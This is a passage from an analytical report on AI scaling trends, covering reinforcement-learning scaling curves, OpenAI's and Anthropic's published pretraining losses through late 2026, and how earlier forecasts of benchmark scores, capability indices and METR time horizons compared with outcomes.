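Here C is the reinforcement-learning compute so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. With compute on a logarithmic axis, the curve is S-shaped like the ones for pretraining, but it levels off at a ceiling determined by the data rather than at 100%.

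Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and correctly predicted the scores up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. These forecasts reached only two to three times the compute used for the fit, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's programming scores from models with at most a thousandth of its compute.

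The ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other common choices, such as how to average the training signal across answers, mostly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling. Some recipes that looked better early on would have ended up lower, so a researcher relying on a short trial can pick the wrong one unless they also estimate the ceiling. Based on three repeat runs, the error in that estimate is about two percentage points.

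Raising the limit on answer length during training from 14,000 tokens to about 32,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling on performance. The larger model also had a much higher ceiling, and it surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The effects of reinforcement learning, answer length and pretraining therefore depend on one another, and a rate of improvement measured for one holds only for the values of the other two used in the measurement.

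Gains within a single run can also end quickly. In the experiments that changed one design choice at a time, B was about 2 for the full recipe, which means that going from 10% to 90% of the eventual gain takes only nine times as much compute. OpenAI's line for o1 and o3, however, kept climbing over a 10,000-fold range. The difference may come from the test, the model or the training problems, but a long straight line could plausibly consist of several S-curves, each with a better recipe or more varied problems than the last. Extending such a line means assuming that developers will keep finding improvements.

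Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic axis. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. They then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The straight line better predicted the model trained only on mathematics, but the model also trained on code levelled off, as the S-curve implied. Formulas that fit the measured range about equally well can therefore give different predictions even before compute doubles.

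Predictions were also reliable on mathematics, the training subject, but much less so on coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had used an easier test by fitting their curves to problems from the training collection, although their model's AIME scores also rose steadily. Results from outside language models are similar. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) predicted performance in two video games with up to 100 times more compute, but they argue that a scaling law need not exist for every task.

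### Better base models learn faster

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to test whether strong base models gain more from reasoning training than weak ones. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it got every move of the solution right. The results of 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning fit the form

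score = f(pretraining loss) + g(parameters, training tokens) × log10(RL compute ÷ 10^20)

The first term is the score with 10^20 FLOP of reinforcement learning, and it rises as pretraining loss falls. The second term contains the slope g, the gain in score per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The slope was steeper for models pretrained on more games, and slightly steeper for larger models. Extra pretraining therefore gave reinforcement learning a better starting point and increased the gain from each further tenfold increase.

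Pretraining loss predicted scores better after a lot of reinforcement learning than after a little. The rank correlation (1 would mean a perfect match in order) rose from 0.93 to 0.99. Along the fitted frontier, the optimal share of total compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million.

Chess puzzles have exact answers and a tiny vocabulary, and the largest compute budgets in the forecast were 10^21 FLOP, far below those of frontier models. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they took versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens and trained them on mathematics. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* reports that lower pretraining loss also led to better results from reinforcement learning in a commercial-scale coding model.

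If this holds at the frontier, the identity that adds the yearly gain from compute to the yearly gain from everything else is missing a term for their interaction. The value of a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would then depend on how much reinforcement learning follows.

### When reinforcement learning caught up with pretraining

Reinforcement learning initially used so little compute that developers could scale it up very quickly. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argued that this rapid growth could not last. OpenAI had used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, and released o3 four months after o1. At that pace, reasoning training would soon take as much compute as the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. Its growth would then have to slow to about fourfold a year, the rate at which total training compute was growing.

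If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows a thousandfold in a year, which is three tenfold increases. Fourfold growth in a year is only 0.6 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the yearly gain from more reinforcement learning should fall by 80% once the limit is reached and growth slows to fourfold a year.

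The initial amount of compute used for reinforcement learning was uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1 used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of its base model's pretraining compute. The share was below 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and below 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, though both had also learned from the written reasoning of other models. Khatri and colleagues put the share much lower, at 3.75%, for R1-Zero, a sister model of R1, based on 100,000 GPU-hours. Even at the chips' full 16-bit speed, that time allows only 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* assumes that reinforcement learning uses just 5–20% of a chip's capacity, which would reduce the total to 2–7 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 1–2% of pretraining. DeepSeek may therefore have had room to increase reinforcement learning compute 40-fold or more before it matched pretraining, rather than the fivefold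 implied by the 20% estimate.

Some developers reached parity between reinforcement learning and pretraining compute about when Epoch AI expected. According to Ord, a chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In early 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* announced a coding model with 20 times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor on the same base model. Its post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model. Passing parity is easier with a modest base model than with a frontier one, so Composer shows that developers are willing to do it but is weaker evidence about the largest models.

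The predicted slowdown in compute growth is plausible. Most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, apparently including post-training, which is too little to allow thousandfold yearly growth. But capability growth did not slow. The frontier on the ECI rose about 15 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at about the same rate from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

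Epoch AI had allowed for this outcome, noting that better data and algorithms might have caused much of the earlier progress. More varied training tasks, better recipes and stronger base models could have made up for the lost growth in compute. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* states that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training therefore drove 18 months of gains. It adds that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining. The argument about compute was sound, but it was not enough on its own to predict the pace of progress.

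### One model, several scores

Ord's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show how far the length of answers can move a model on a plot of scores against training compute. On MATH Level 5, the model gains 28 points between short and long answers. At Denain's slope of 17 points per tenfold increase, the longer answers move the point as far up as

28 ÷ 17 = 1.65 tenfold increases

in training compute, a factor of about 45. On GPQA Diamond, 15 points at 12 points per tenfold increase correspond to a factor of about 18. The training compute is identical throughout, so the model occupies a vertical stretch of the plot and not a single point. A researcher who tests an older model with short answers and a newer one with long answers could see a large gain from training where there was none.

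Extra inference compute mattered much less before reasoning models. In OpenAI's results, taking a majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score from 9% to 13%, while sampling extra answers raised o1's score by up to 19 percentage points. Earlier studies could therefore usually ignore inference compute without distorting the slopes of the trends they measured.

The number of submissions allowed can change how a model compares with people. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under contest rules, with 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. It would have scored 156 on average if its 50 submissions had been chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

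Adding inference compute to the horizontal axis would not solve the problem, because training happens once and inference happens with every question. One remedy is to compare models at the same budget, though the ranking can depend on the budget chosen. Cheng and colleagues tested models before and after reinforcement learning by the share of problems they solved at least once in a given number of attempts. With one attempt, the trained models usually did better on mathematics, but with 1,024 attempts, the base models often did. Training had made the usual solutions more reliable, but the models produced fewer of the rarer solutions that sometimes worked.

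The reverse happened on BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved. Training on mathematics raised the share solved in one attempt from 4% to 10%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Making many attempts helps only when a program or a person can recognise the correct one, as in the programming contest. For most other uses, the relevant score is the one for a single attempt, which still depends on how long the model may think.

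## Developers' records of pretraining loss, 2022 to 2026

Reinforcement learning and longer answers can raise benchmark scores even when pretraining doesn't improve, so the scores don't show whether pretraining kept improving on its earlier trend. Pretraining loss measures this directly, but leading developers rarely publish it. OpenAI published its loss in November 2026, and Anthropic did the same in December. OpenAI's loss had barely changed for almost three years before it fell quickly in 2026, while Anthropic's had fallen more evenly.

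### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the models the company had trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tracked pretraining loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onwards, it measured every model's loss on the same set of code, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. Because the code is private, copies are unlikely to have reached the training data through the web.

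The last column of the table shows e^(−loss), which is the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token.

| Model | Date | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
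| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The two rounded losses come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the others come from 机器之心. From GPT-4 to o3, the loss fell by only about 0.008 in 25 months. GPT-4.5, which had a larger pretraining run, was the exception. Mowshowitz sees little difference on OpenAI's chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and says pretraining recovered with GPT-5.3.

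A change in how the models divide text into tokens could have hidden some progress early in this flat stretch. GPT-4o's vocabulary is about twice as large as GPT-4's, so its tokens are longer on average and harder to predict. If GPT-4o needs 3% fewer tokens for the same code, its loss of 0.904 would equal 0.877 per GPT-4 token, and the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would be 0.033 instead of 0.006. Mowshowitz mentions the concern that OpenAI did not correct for this. But a missing correction could not explain why GPT-4o and o3, released eleven months apart, have nearly the same loss.

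### The argument that loss measures intelligence

Pachocki published the figures to support a broader argument. He writes that most of modern AI's seemingly diverse techniques for particular abilities only harness the intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a compressor on a very large body of data.

Compression and prediction are two forms of the same task. A program that knows which tokens are likely can give them short codes and save the long codes for surprises. With an ideal code, it needs

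bits per token = loss ÷ ln 2

By this formula, a thousand tokens of OpenAI's code would take about 1,430 bits with GPT-3.5 and 1,100 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A model learns spelling and syntax early in training. To reduce the number of bits further, it has to use subtler regularities, such as what a function is for or which error the next line should handle. This is the main reason to expect a lower loss to bring more general ability.

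On this view, post-training draws out ability that pretraining has already created. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly argues that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets the model apply it. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce the loss. Loss should therefore measure something that longer answers can't supply.

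Loss also has the practical advantages of summing up broad ability in one number and saturating less easily than a benchmark. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it might give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Kaplan opposes using loss to set a limit on AI development, but he calls it an excellent research tool and says it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

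The evidence linking particular losses to particular abilities is much weaker. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he says he doesn't know what they will be. But the model at 0.76 was also trained with far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o, so its loss alone can't account for the results. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

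Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties with pretraining loss that Pachocki acknowledges. Losses are hard to compare between companies, are detached from tests that developers can act on, and don't reflect advances outside pretraining. The lowest loss any model could reach is also unknown, which affects any attempt to translate loss back into compute.

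### METR's two-segment fit

Two days after OpenAI's release, METR researchers fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend to the losses of the released models. Cotra and Denain, with their colleague Tom Cunningham, put the bend in February 2026:

before the bend: loss falls by about 0.022 a year

after the bend: loss falls by about 0.156 a year

The second line is 7.1 times as steep, so the loss fell about as much in one month after the bend as in seven months before it. 机器之心 reports that METR's range for the speed-up is roughly 4 to 10 times. The fit leaves out OpenAI's unreleased model, whose loss is 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra. That gap equals about two months of progress at the new rate, or sixteen months at the old one.

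However, a straight line fits the years before 2026 poorly, so the factor of seven does not describe the change in rate well. The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in at most fifteen months, a rate of at least 0.065 a year, which is three times the slope of METR's first line. It then fell by about 0.004 a year from GPT-4 to o3. The 2026 rate is about forty times the rate from GPT-4 to o3, but at most about two and a half times the rate from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

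The choice of starting model matters for the same reason. OpenAI's lowest loss to date fell by about 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by 0.067 a year, about four times as fast, from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining clearly improved faster in 2026 than in the three years before. But if the loss had kept falling at 0.065 a year after GPT-4, it would have reached about 0.67 by November 2026, well below GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. Scaling laws give good reason to expect a slower fall than that, but the comparison still doesn't show whether OpenAI had moved ahead of its earlier trend or had only made up for slow progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

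### How much effective compute the fall represents

To compare the fall with earlier trends, it helps to convert it into effective compute. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough conversion. Near Chinchilla's scale, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. If E is the floor, the fall from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra required

tenfold increases = ln[(0.876 − E) ÷ (0.761 − E)] ÷ 0.41

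| Assumed floor for OpenAI's code | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2× |
| 0.4 | 5× |
| 0.6 | 20× |
| 0.7 | 380× |

The floor can't be above 0.732, because the unreleased model has already reached that loss, but OpenAI has published nothing that narrows it down much further. The Chinchilla exponents also come from ordinary text and may differ for code. The measured fall could therefore reflect either a modest improvement or an enormous one.

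At earlier growth rates, with training compute growing 4.5-fold and efficiency threefold each year, effective compute would have grown about ninetyfold in the 21 months between the two models. OpenAI needed less than that to lower its loss from 0.876 to 0.761, unless the floor is above roughly 0.65. The sharp bend in its loss curve could have appeared without an unusual burst of compute or invention, if ordinary growth reached OpenAI's base models all at once after a long delay.

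### Delayed research, automated research or a measurement error

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for this kind of delay. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, as SemiAnalysis reported. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used computing capacity that it had been unable to exploit. Five or six months separate Spud from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was time for several steps up in scale, perhaps overlapping.

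gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out. The timing fits well, since Spud appeared within about a month of the bend. The explanation also accounts for the stall, which an explanation of the later speed-up alone would leave unexplained.

Alternatively, AI systems may have begun to do much of the research on pretraining. Mowshowitz reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025, mostly because of AI's contribution to research. Something similar could have happened at OpenAI. If the fall in loss came from a backlog, it should soon slow as the backlog runs out, whereas growing help from AI could sustain or increase the pace. The unreleased model shows that the fall had not ended by November 2026. Pachocki thinks a similar burst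 of pretraining advances is conceivable as early as 2027, but one more burst would be compatible with either explanation.

Several companies may also have adopted better methods at the same time. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, infers from the loss curves that new methods worth about a threefold increase in effective compute became available in 2026. He also thinks both companies continue to pretrain existing models between releases. If so, some of the points represent later versions of one model rather than separate attempts to build a better one. He suspects, for example, that Claude Fable 5.2 is Claude Fable 5 with more training. These are informed guesses that the companies have not confirmed.

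Ord suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it is possible, since OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. Because all the models predict the same code, the small sample adds less noise to the trend than it would if each model were tested on different code. But if the sample over-represents one style of programming, a change in the training data could improve results on the sample without improving predictions of code in general.

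Ord objects more specifically that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test made of code exaggerates their progress. Ivanov found that the choice of text mattered little for the open-weight models he studied, so a shift towards code is less likely to explain the whole bend. But his results agreed less well across single datasets than across mixtures, and OpenAI's test is a single dataset. OpenAI may also have changed its training mix more than the open developers did.

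Some other changes to training can shift the loss without affecting what the finished model can do. 机器之心 reports several examples from Kaplan, including a different schedule for reducing the learning rate at the end of training and additional training objectives. Kaplan worries that companies under a loss limit would use such changes to make their models look weaker. OpenAI had no such incentive when it trained the models on its chart, but routine changes to its training methods could have accidentally shifted some of the points.

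More data would help to separate these explanations. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. If the models after February 2026 lay much further along the old curve, more compute would be the cause, whereas better methods or data would be the cause if they lay below it. Losses on several other kinds of text would test Ord's objection. To tell human research from automated research, outsiders would also need to know when OpenAI discovered each improvement, since the AI systems of 2026 contributed little to a method found in 2024 and first used in 2026.

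### Anthropic's curve beside OpenAI's

Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses on 4 December 2026. They are an independent check on whether pretraining sped up across the industry. These are the main points on the loss curve, from 机器之心.

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
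| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Faisal reports that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, because each company uses its own code and its own units. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) points out that Anthropic's models also divide text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. For example, if two models have the same total loss of 600 on a program, but one divides it into 800 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.375.

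Comparing the slopes of the same company's loss curve before and after a date cancels out differences in units. It only partly cancels out differences in the test code, because loss has a different floor on simple code than on difficult code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for comparing the companies' models directly.

The loss of Anthropic's models fell by about 0.021 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model of November. The curve may have steepened, but seven months of data can't establish a lasting change, and ending with an unreleased model makes the later rate look faster. The figures support a smaller change than the sharp downward turn in 2026 that 机器之心 describes.

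Anthropic's curve therefore shows nothing like the sevenfold change in OpenAI's. This favours gw's account, because both companies have capable AI systems to help with research, but only OpenAI is known to have had a long pretraining failure to recover from. AI may still have made a smaller contribution. The possible doubling in Anthropic's rate is about the size of METR's estimate for the company's overall speed-up, although better post-training could account for much of that estimate without lowering the loss.

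### Loss and capability at different speeds

From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's loss changed little, but its ECI score rose from 126 to 152, according to Epoch AI. At the average Llama slope of 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gain would have taken about 600 times as much pretraining compute. Someone forecasting from loss alone would have expected almost none of the gain. The comparisons of models with equal loss suggest that the arrival of reasoning models explains much of it.

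According to 机器之心, METR itself noted that when pretraining sped up, capability as measured by the ECI showed no acceleration of similar size. The relation between loss and capability is therefore unstable. Scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, clearly show the contrast between pretraining and capability.

| OpenAI models | Period | Fall in loss per year | AECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
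| GPT-4o to o3 | May 2024 to April 2025 | 0.002 | 24 |
| o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra | April 2025 to November 2026 | 0.089 | 17 |

The loss fell about forty times as fast in the second period, while capability rose more slowly. The comparison is somewhat biased against pretraining, because the first period includes the one-off jump to reasoning models and the second begins ten months before the bend in METR's trend. Anthropic also tested OpenAI's models in their public configurations, so their scores may be lower than the best they could reach. Even with these corrections, the rise in capability would not have sped up as much as the fall in loss.

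The line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 predicted a score 21 points too low for o3, but its prediction of 178 for GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the actual score of 176.4. This looks like two errors cancelling out. Reasoning training should have put GPT-6.2 Astra well above a line drawn through two non-reasoning models. Since it didn't, further falls in loss probably added fewer points than equal falls between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The line may also have been too steep to begin with, because GPT-4.5 had newer post-training than GPT-4o as well as a better base model.

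The breaks in the capability and loss trends don't coincide either. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's capability trend sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. OpenAI's loss trend broke about seventeen months after the first reasoning models. Reinforcement learning therefore raised capability first, on base models that had hardly improved, and better pretraining later raised it further.

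Extrapolating the loss itself would also have failed. Extending METR's first line from February 2026 gives a loss of roughly 0.87 for November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was about 0.1 lower, a drop that would have taken nearly five years at the earlier rate.

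## Forecasts made from the earlier trends, checked against what happened

Extending the slow line through OpenAI's losses tests the trend only in hindsight. Since 2020, forecasters have also published predictions of benchmark scores, capability indices and time horizons, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to check them. Curves relating scores to compute were fairly accurate up to about ten times the compute of the models they were fitted to. Most forecasts made several years ahead were too low, often because researchers introduced a new method.

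### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Lukas Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, made an early and detailed forecast from the benchmark results of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper. He could not simply extend a line through model size. OpenAI had trained all eight on 300 billion tokens, far more than was efficient for the small ones, which made them look too good beside the largest. He worked in three steps:

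1. Rescale the scores in 11 categories of task so that guessing earns 0 and the best achievable score earns 1.
2. Fit straight lines and S-curves to these scores against the logarithm of pretraining loss.
3. Use the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate the parameters, text and FLOP needed for each loss.

The curves implied that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of about $1 billion. Finnveden would have been somewhat surprised if 100 times the compute had been enough. He thought 100,000 to a million times would more likely than not be enough, before allowing for better algorithms. He also expected that a model with near-perfect scores would still be much worse than people at many important tasks.

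*PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) added Google's PaLM to the earlier graphs, and a follow-up added GPT-4 a year later. GPT-4 had used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. OpenAI had published its results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in the graphs. GPT-4 was on the trend on average, scoring above it on ARC, on it on HellaSwag, and below it on WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to, and DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic.

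That was an easier test than the factor of 67 suggests, because Finnveden had by then fitted the curves to PaLM as well, which left only about an eightfold increase in compute to extrapolate. He had also replaced the Kaplan scaling laws with those of Hoffmann and colleagues, which predict faster progress, and all four benchmarks were close to saturation. Finnveden had expected better algorithms and fine-tuning to lift GPT-4 above the curve, so a result exactly on it may have been slightly disappointing.

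Owen also found that average scores were easier to predict than scores on single tasks. He predicted the scores of models with about ten times the compute of those he had fitted. His predictions of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, were off by 6 percentage points on average. For individual BIG-Bench tasks, they were typically off by 18 points. Ruan and colleagues' predictions were more accurate, but they required the models' scores on other benchmarks.

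### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. The best MATH score was then 6.9%, and they expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected such fast progress.

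The best MATH score in June 2022 was 50.3%, almost the level forecasters had predicted for June 2025. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 68%. They had considered both results very unlikely. They also underestimated progress on a test of recognising actions in video, but overestimated it on a test of images altered to fool the model.

On the day the MATH question closed, Google released Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematical text. Minerva raised the record from about 7% to about 50%, which made the forecast too low. Had the question closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been too high. Minerva wrote out its working and took a majority vote over many answers, and nobody had published MATH results with either technique when the contest opened. Scale accounted for a smaller part of the gain. PaLM had used eight times GPT-3's compute, which accounts for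 about 15 of the 43 points at the slope Denain found on the hardest MATH problems. This estimate is rough because the slope comes from later models and a harder test.

Better-informed forecasters did no better at first. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, for a forecast of MATH scores in 2026. In 2022, Minerva reached a score at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

In the next round, forecasters who considered particular improvements did better. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. For MATH, he added up what larger models, more mathematical training text and better step-by-step reasoning might each contribute. The actual score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast. On MMLU, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, which fell at his 66th percentile, while the median forecast from Hypermind's forecasters was 72.5%. Two questions can't establish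 anyone's skill, but his method allowed for techniques that nobody had yet combined, which extrapolating from past MATH scores could not do.

### The ECI in November 2026

The ECI allows a complete worked example, because Epoch AI publishes both the scores and the trend lines. The target date is 12 November 2026, in the week that Epoch AI reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The non-reasoning line rises 6 points a year, and GPT-4.5 was its last model, 1.71 years earlier:

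137.6 + 6 × 1.71 = 147.9

The reasoning line rises 14 points a year from o1-mini, released 2.17 years earlier:

136.6 + 14 × 2.17 = 167.0

The forecast from the non-reasoning trend is 26 points too low, which is more than four years of progress at that trend's rate. The trend would not have reached 174 until 2031. The forecast from the reasoning trend is 7 points too low, or about six months of progress at its rate. Epoch AI's fitted line, which passes slightly above o1-mini, forecasts 168.0, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record-setting model.

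The 26-point gap has three parts. When GPT-4.5 came out, the reasoning line was already 6 points above it. Over the following 20 months, the reasoning line gained 14 points more than the non-reasoning line would have. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 6 points above the reasoning line.

However, a forecaster in September 2024 could not have calculated the 6-point rate, because it includes five non-reasoning models that came out later. The next table shows what lines fitted at different times would have predicted. The lines use today's scores, and the one ending in April 2024 starts from GPT-4 Turbo's score.

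| Records used | Points a year | Forecast for November 2026 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to June 2024 | 2.3 | 134 | 40 |
| December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 149 | 25 |
| Non-reasoning models to February 2025 | 6 | 148 | 26 |
| All models to autumn 2025 (Ho and colleagues) | 13.1 | 166 | 8 |
| Reasoning models to August 2025 | 14.0 | 168 | 6 |

Every reasonable line from the pre-reasoning era falls well short of the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 scored. Even at 11 points a year, the top of Epoch AI's interval for the period before April 2024, the forecast is only 156. A line fitted after a year of reasoning models, through the six record-setters from o1-mini to GPT-5, predicts 162.1 for June 2026.

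Ho and colleagues made their forecast by fitting a single line to all the record-setting models they had, from both eras. They expected the frontier to rise by 0.55 units a year on their original scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), reaching about 4.4 units, or 192 on the ECI scale, by October 2028. From 174 in November 2026, the frontier would reach that level on time by gaining only about 9 points a year. They warned that their method ignores the causes of the trend, so it can't predict a slowdown.

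Epoch AI recalculates all the scores as new results come in, holding only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 fixed, so a forecast and its outcome may be on slightly different scales. The changes have been small so far. After conversion to the ECI scale, the scores that Ho and colleagues gave 15 other models in 2025 are all within 2.3 points of the current ones. Scores far above GPT-5 are less certain because no fixed point lies beyond it. If a later recalculation compressed that part of the scale by a tenth, Claude Fable 5.2 would drop to about 172, still 24 points above the non-reasoning forecast.

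A score at the top of the interval could mean that progress sped up again in 2026. One model is weak evidence for that, but METR's assessment of Anthropic also suggests a speedup. Mowshowitz thinks the doubling METR reported is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems increasingly speed up AI research. Even a forecast that assumed acceleration may therefore have underestimated the pace of progress.

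Predicting ECI scores correctly would not have shown how useful the models are at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in the title, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, although those two have the highest ECI scores.

### METR's time horizon

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from a time horizon that had been doubling every seven months. At that rate, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. METR also noted that the horizon might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but it had data on only six models from that period.

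Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, allows a test almost a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of one hour. Doubling every seven months from that point would give 3.1 hours, and the faster rates would give about 5 to 14. Cotra reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is very wide, but its lower end of 5.3 hours is still above the seven-month forecast. If doubling had immediately returned to every seven months after Opus 4.6, the horizon would reach 167 hours in about April 2028, before the start of the range that Kwa and colleagues gave.

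In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her forecast to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40, because recent progress might be faster than that trend. By 5 March, less than two months later, she considered the forecast much too conservative. She had also predicted an ECI score of 169 for the end of 2026 by continuing the recent rate of about 15 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 exceeded that score by 5 points, weeks before the year ended.

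Ho and colleagues offered a way to forecast the horizon from benchmark scores:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.0 on the ECI, or 2.86 on Ho and colleagues' original scale, and their formula converts that score to a predicted time horizon of 6.5 hours. METR measured 12 hours, but much of the difference comes from its revision of the tasks. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to results on the original tasks, and the revised ones raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. The same adjustment would raise the prediction to about 10 hours. The relation between ECI score and time horizon therefore held up reasonably well on a model released after the formula was fitted.

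Forecasters have also expected too much. Ryan Greenblatt had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached about two and a quarter hours. In a survey about the end of 2025, Cotra's December 2024 forecasts were too high for nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3, about a week after her forecast. These cases make it unlikely that forecasters are simply too cautious by temperament.

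### Why the forecasts missed

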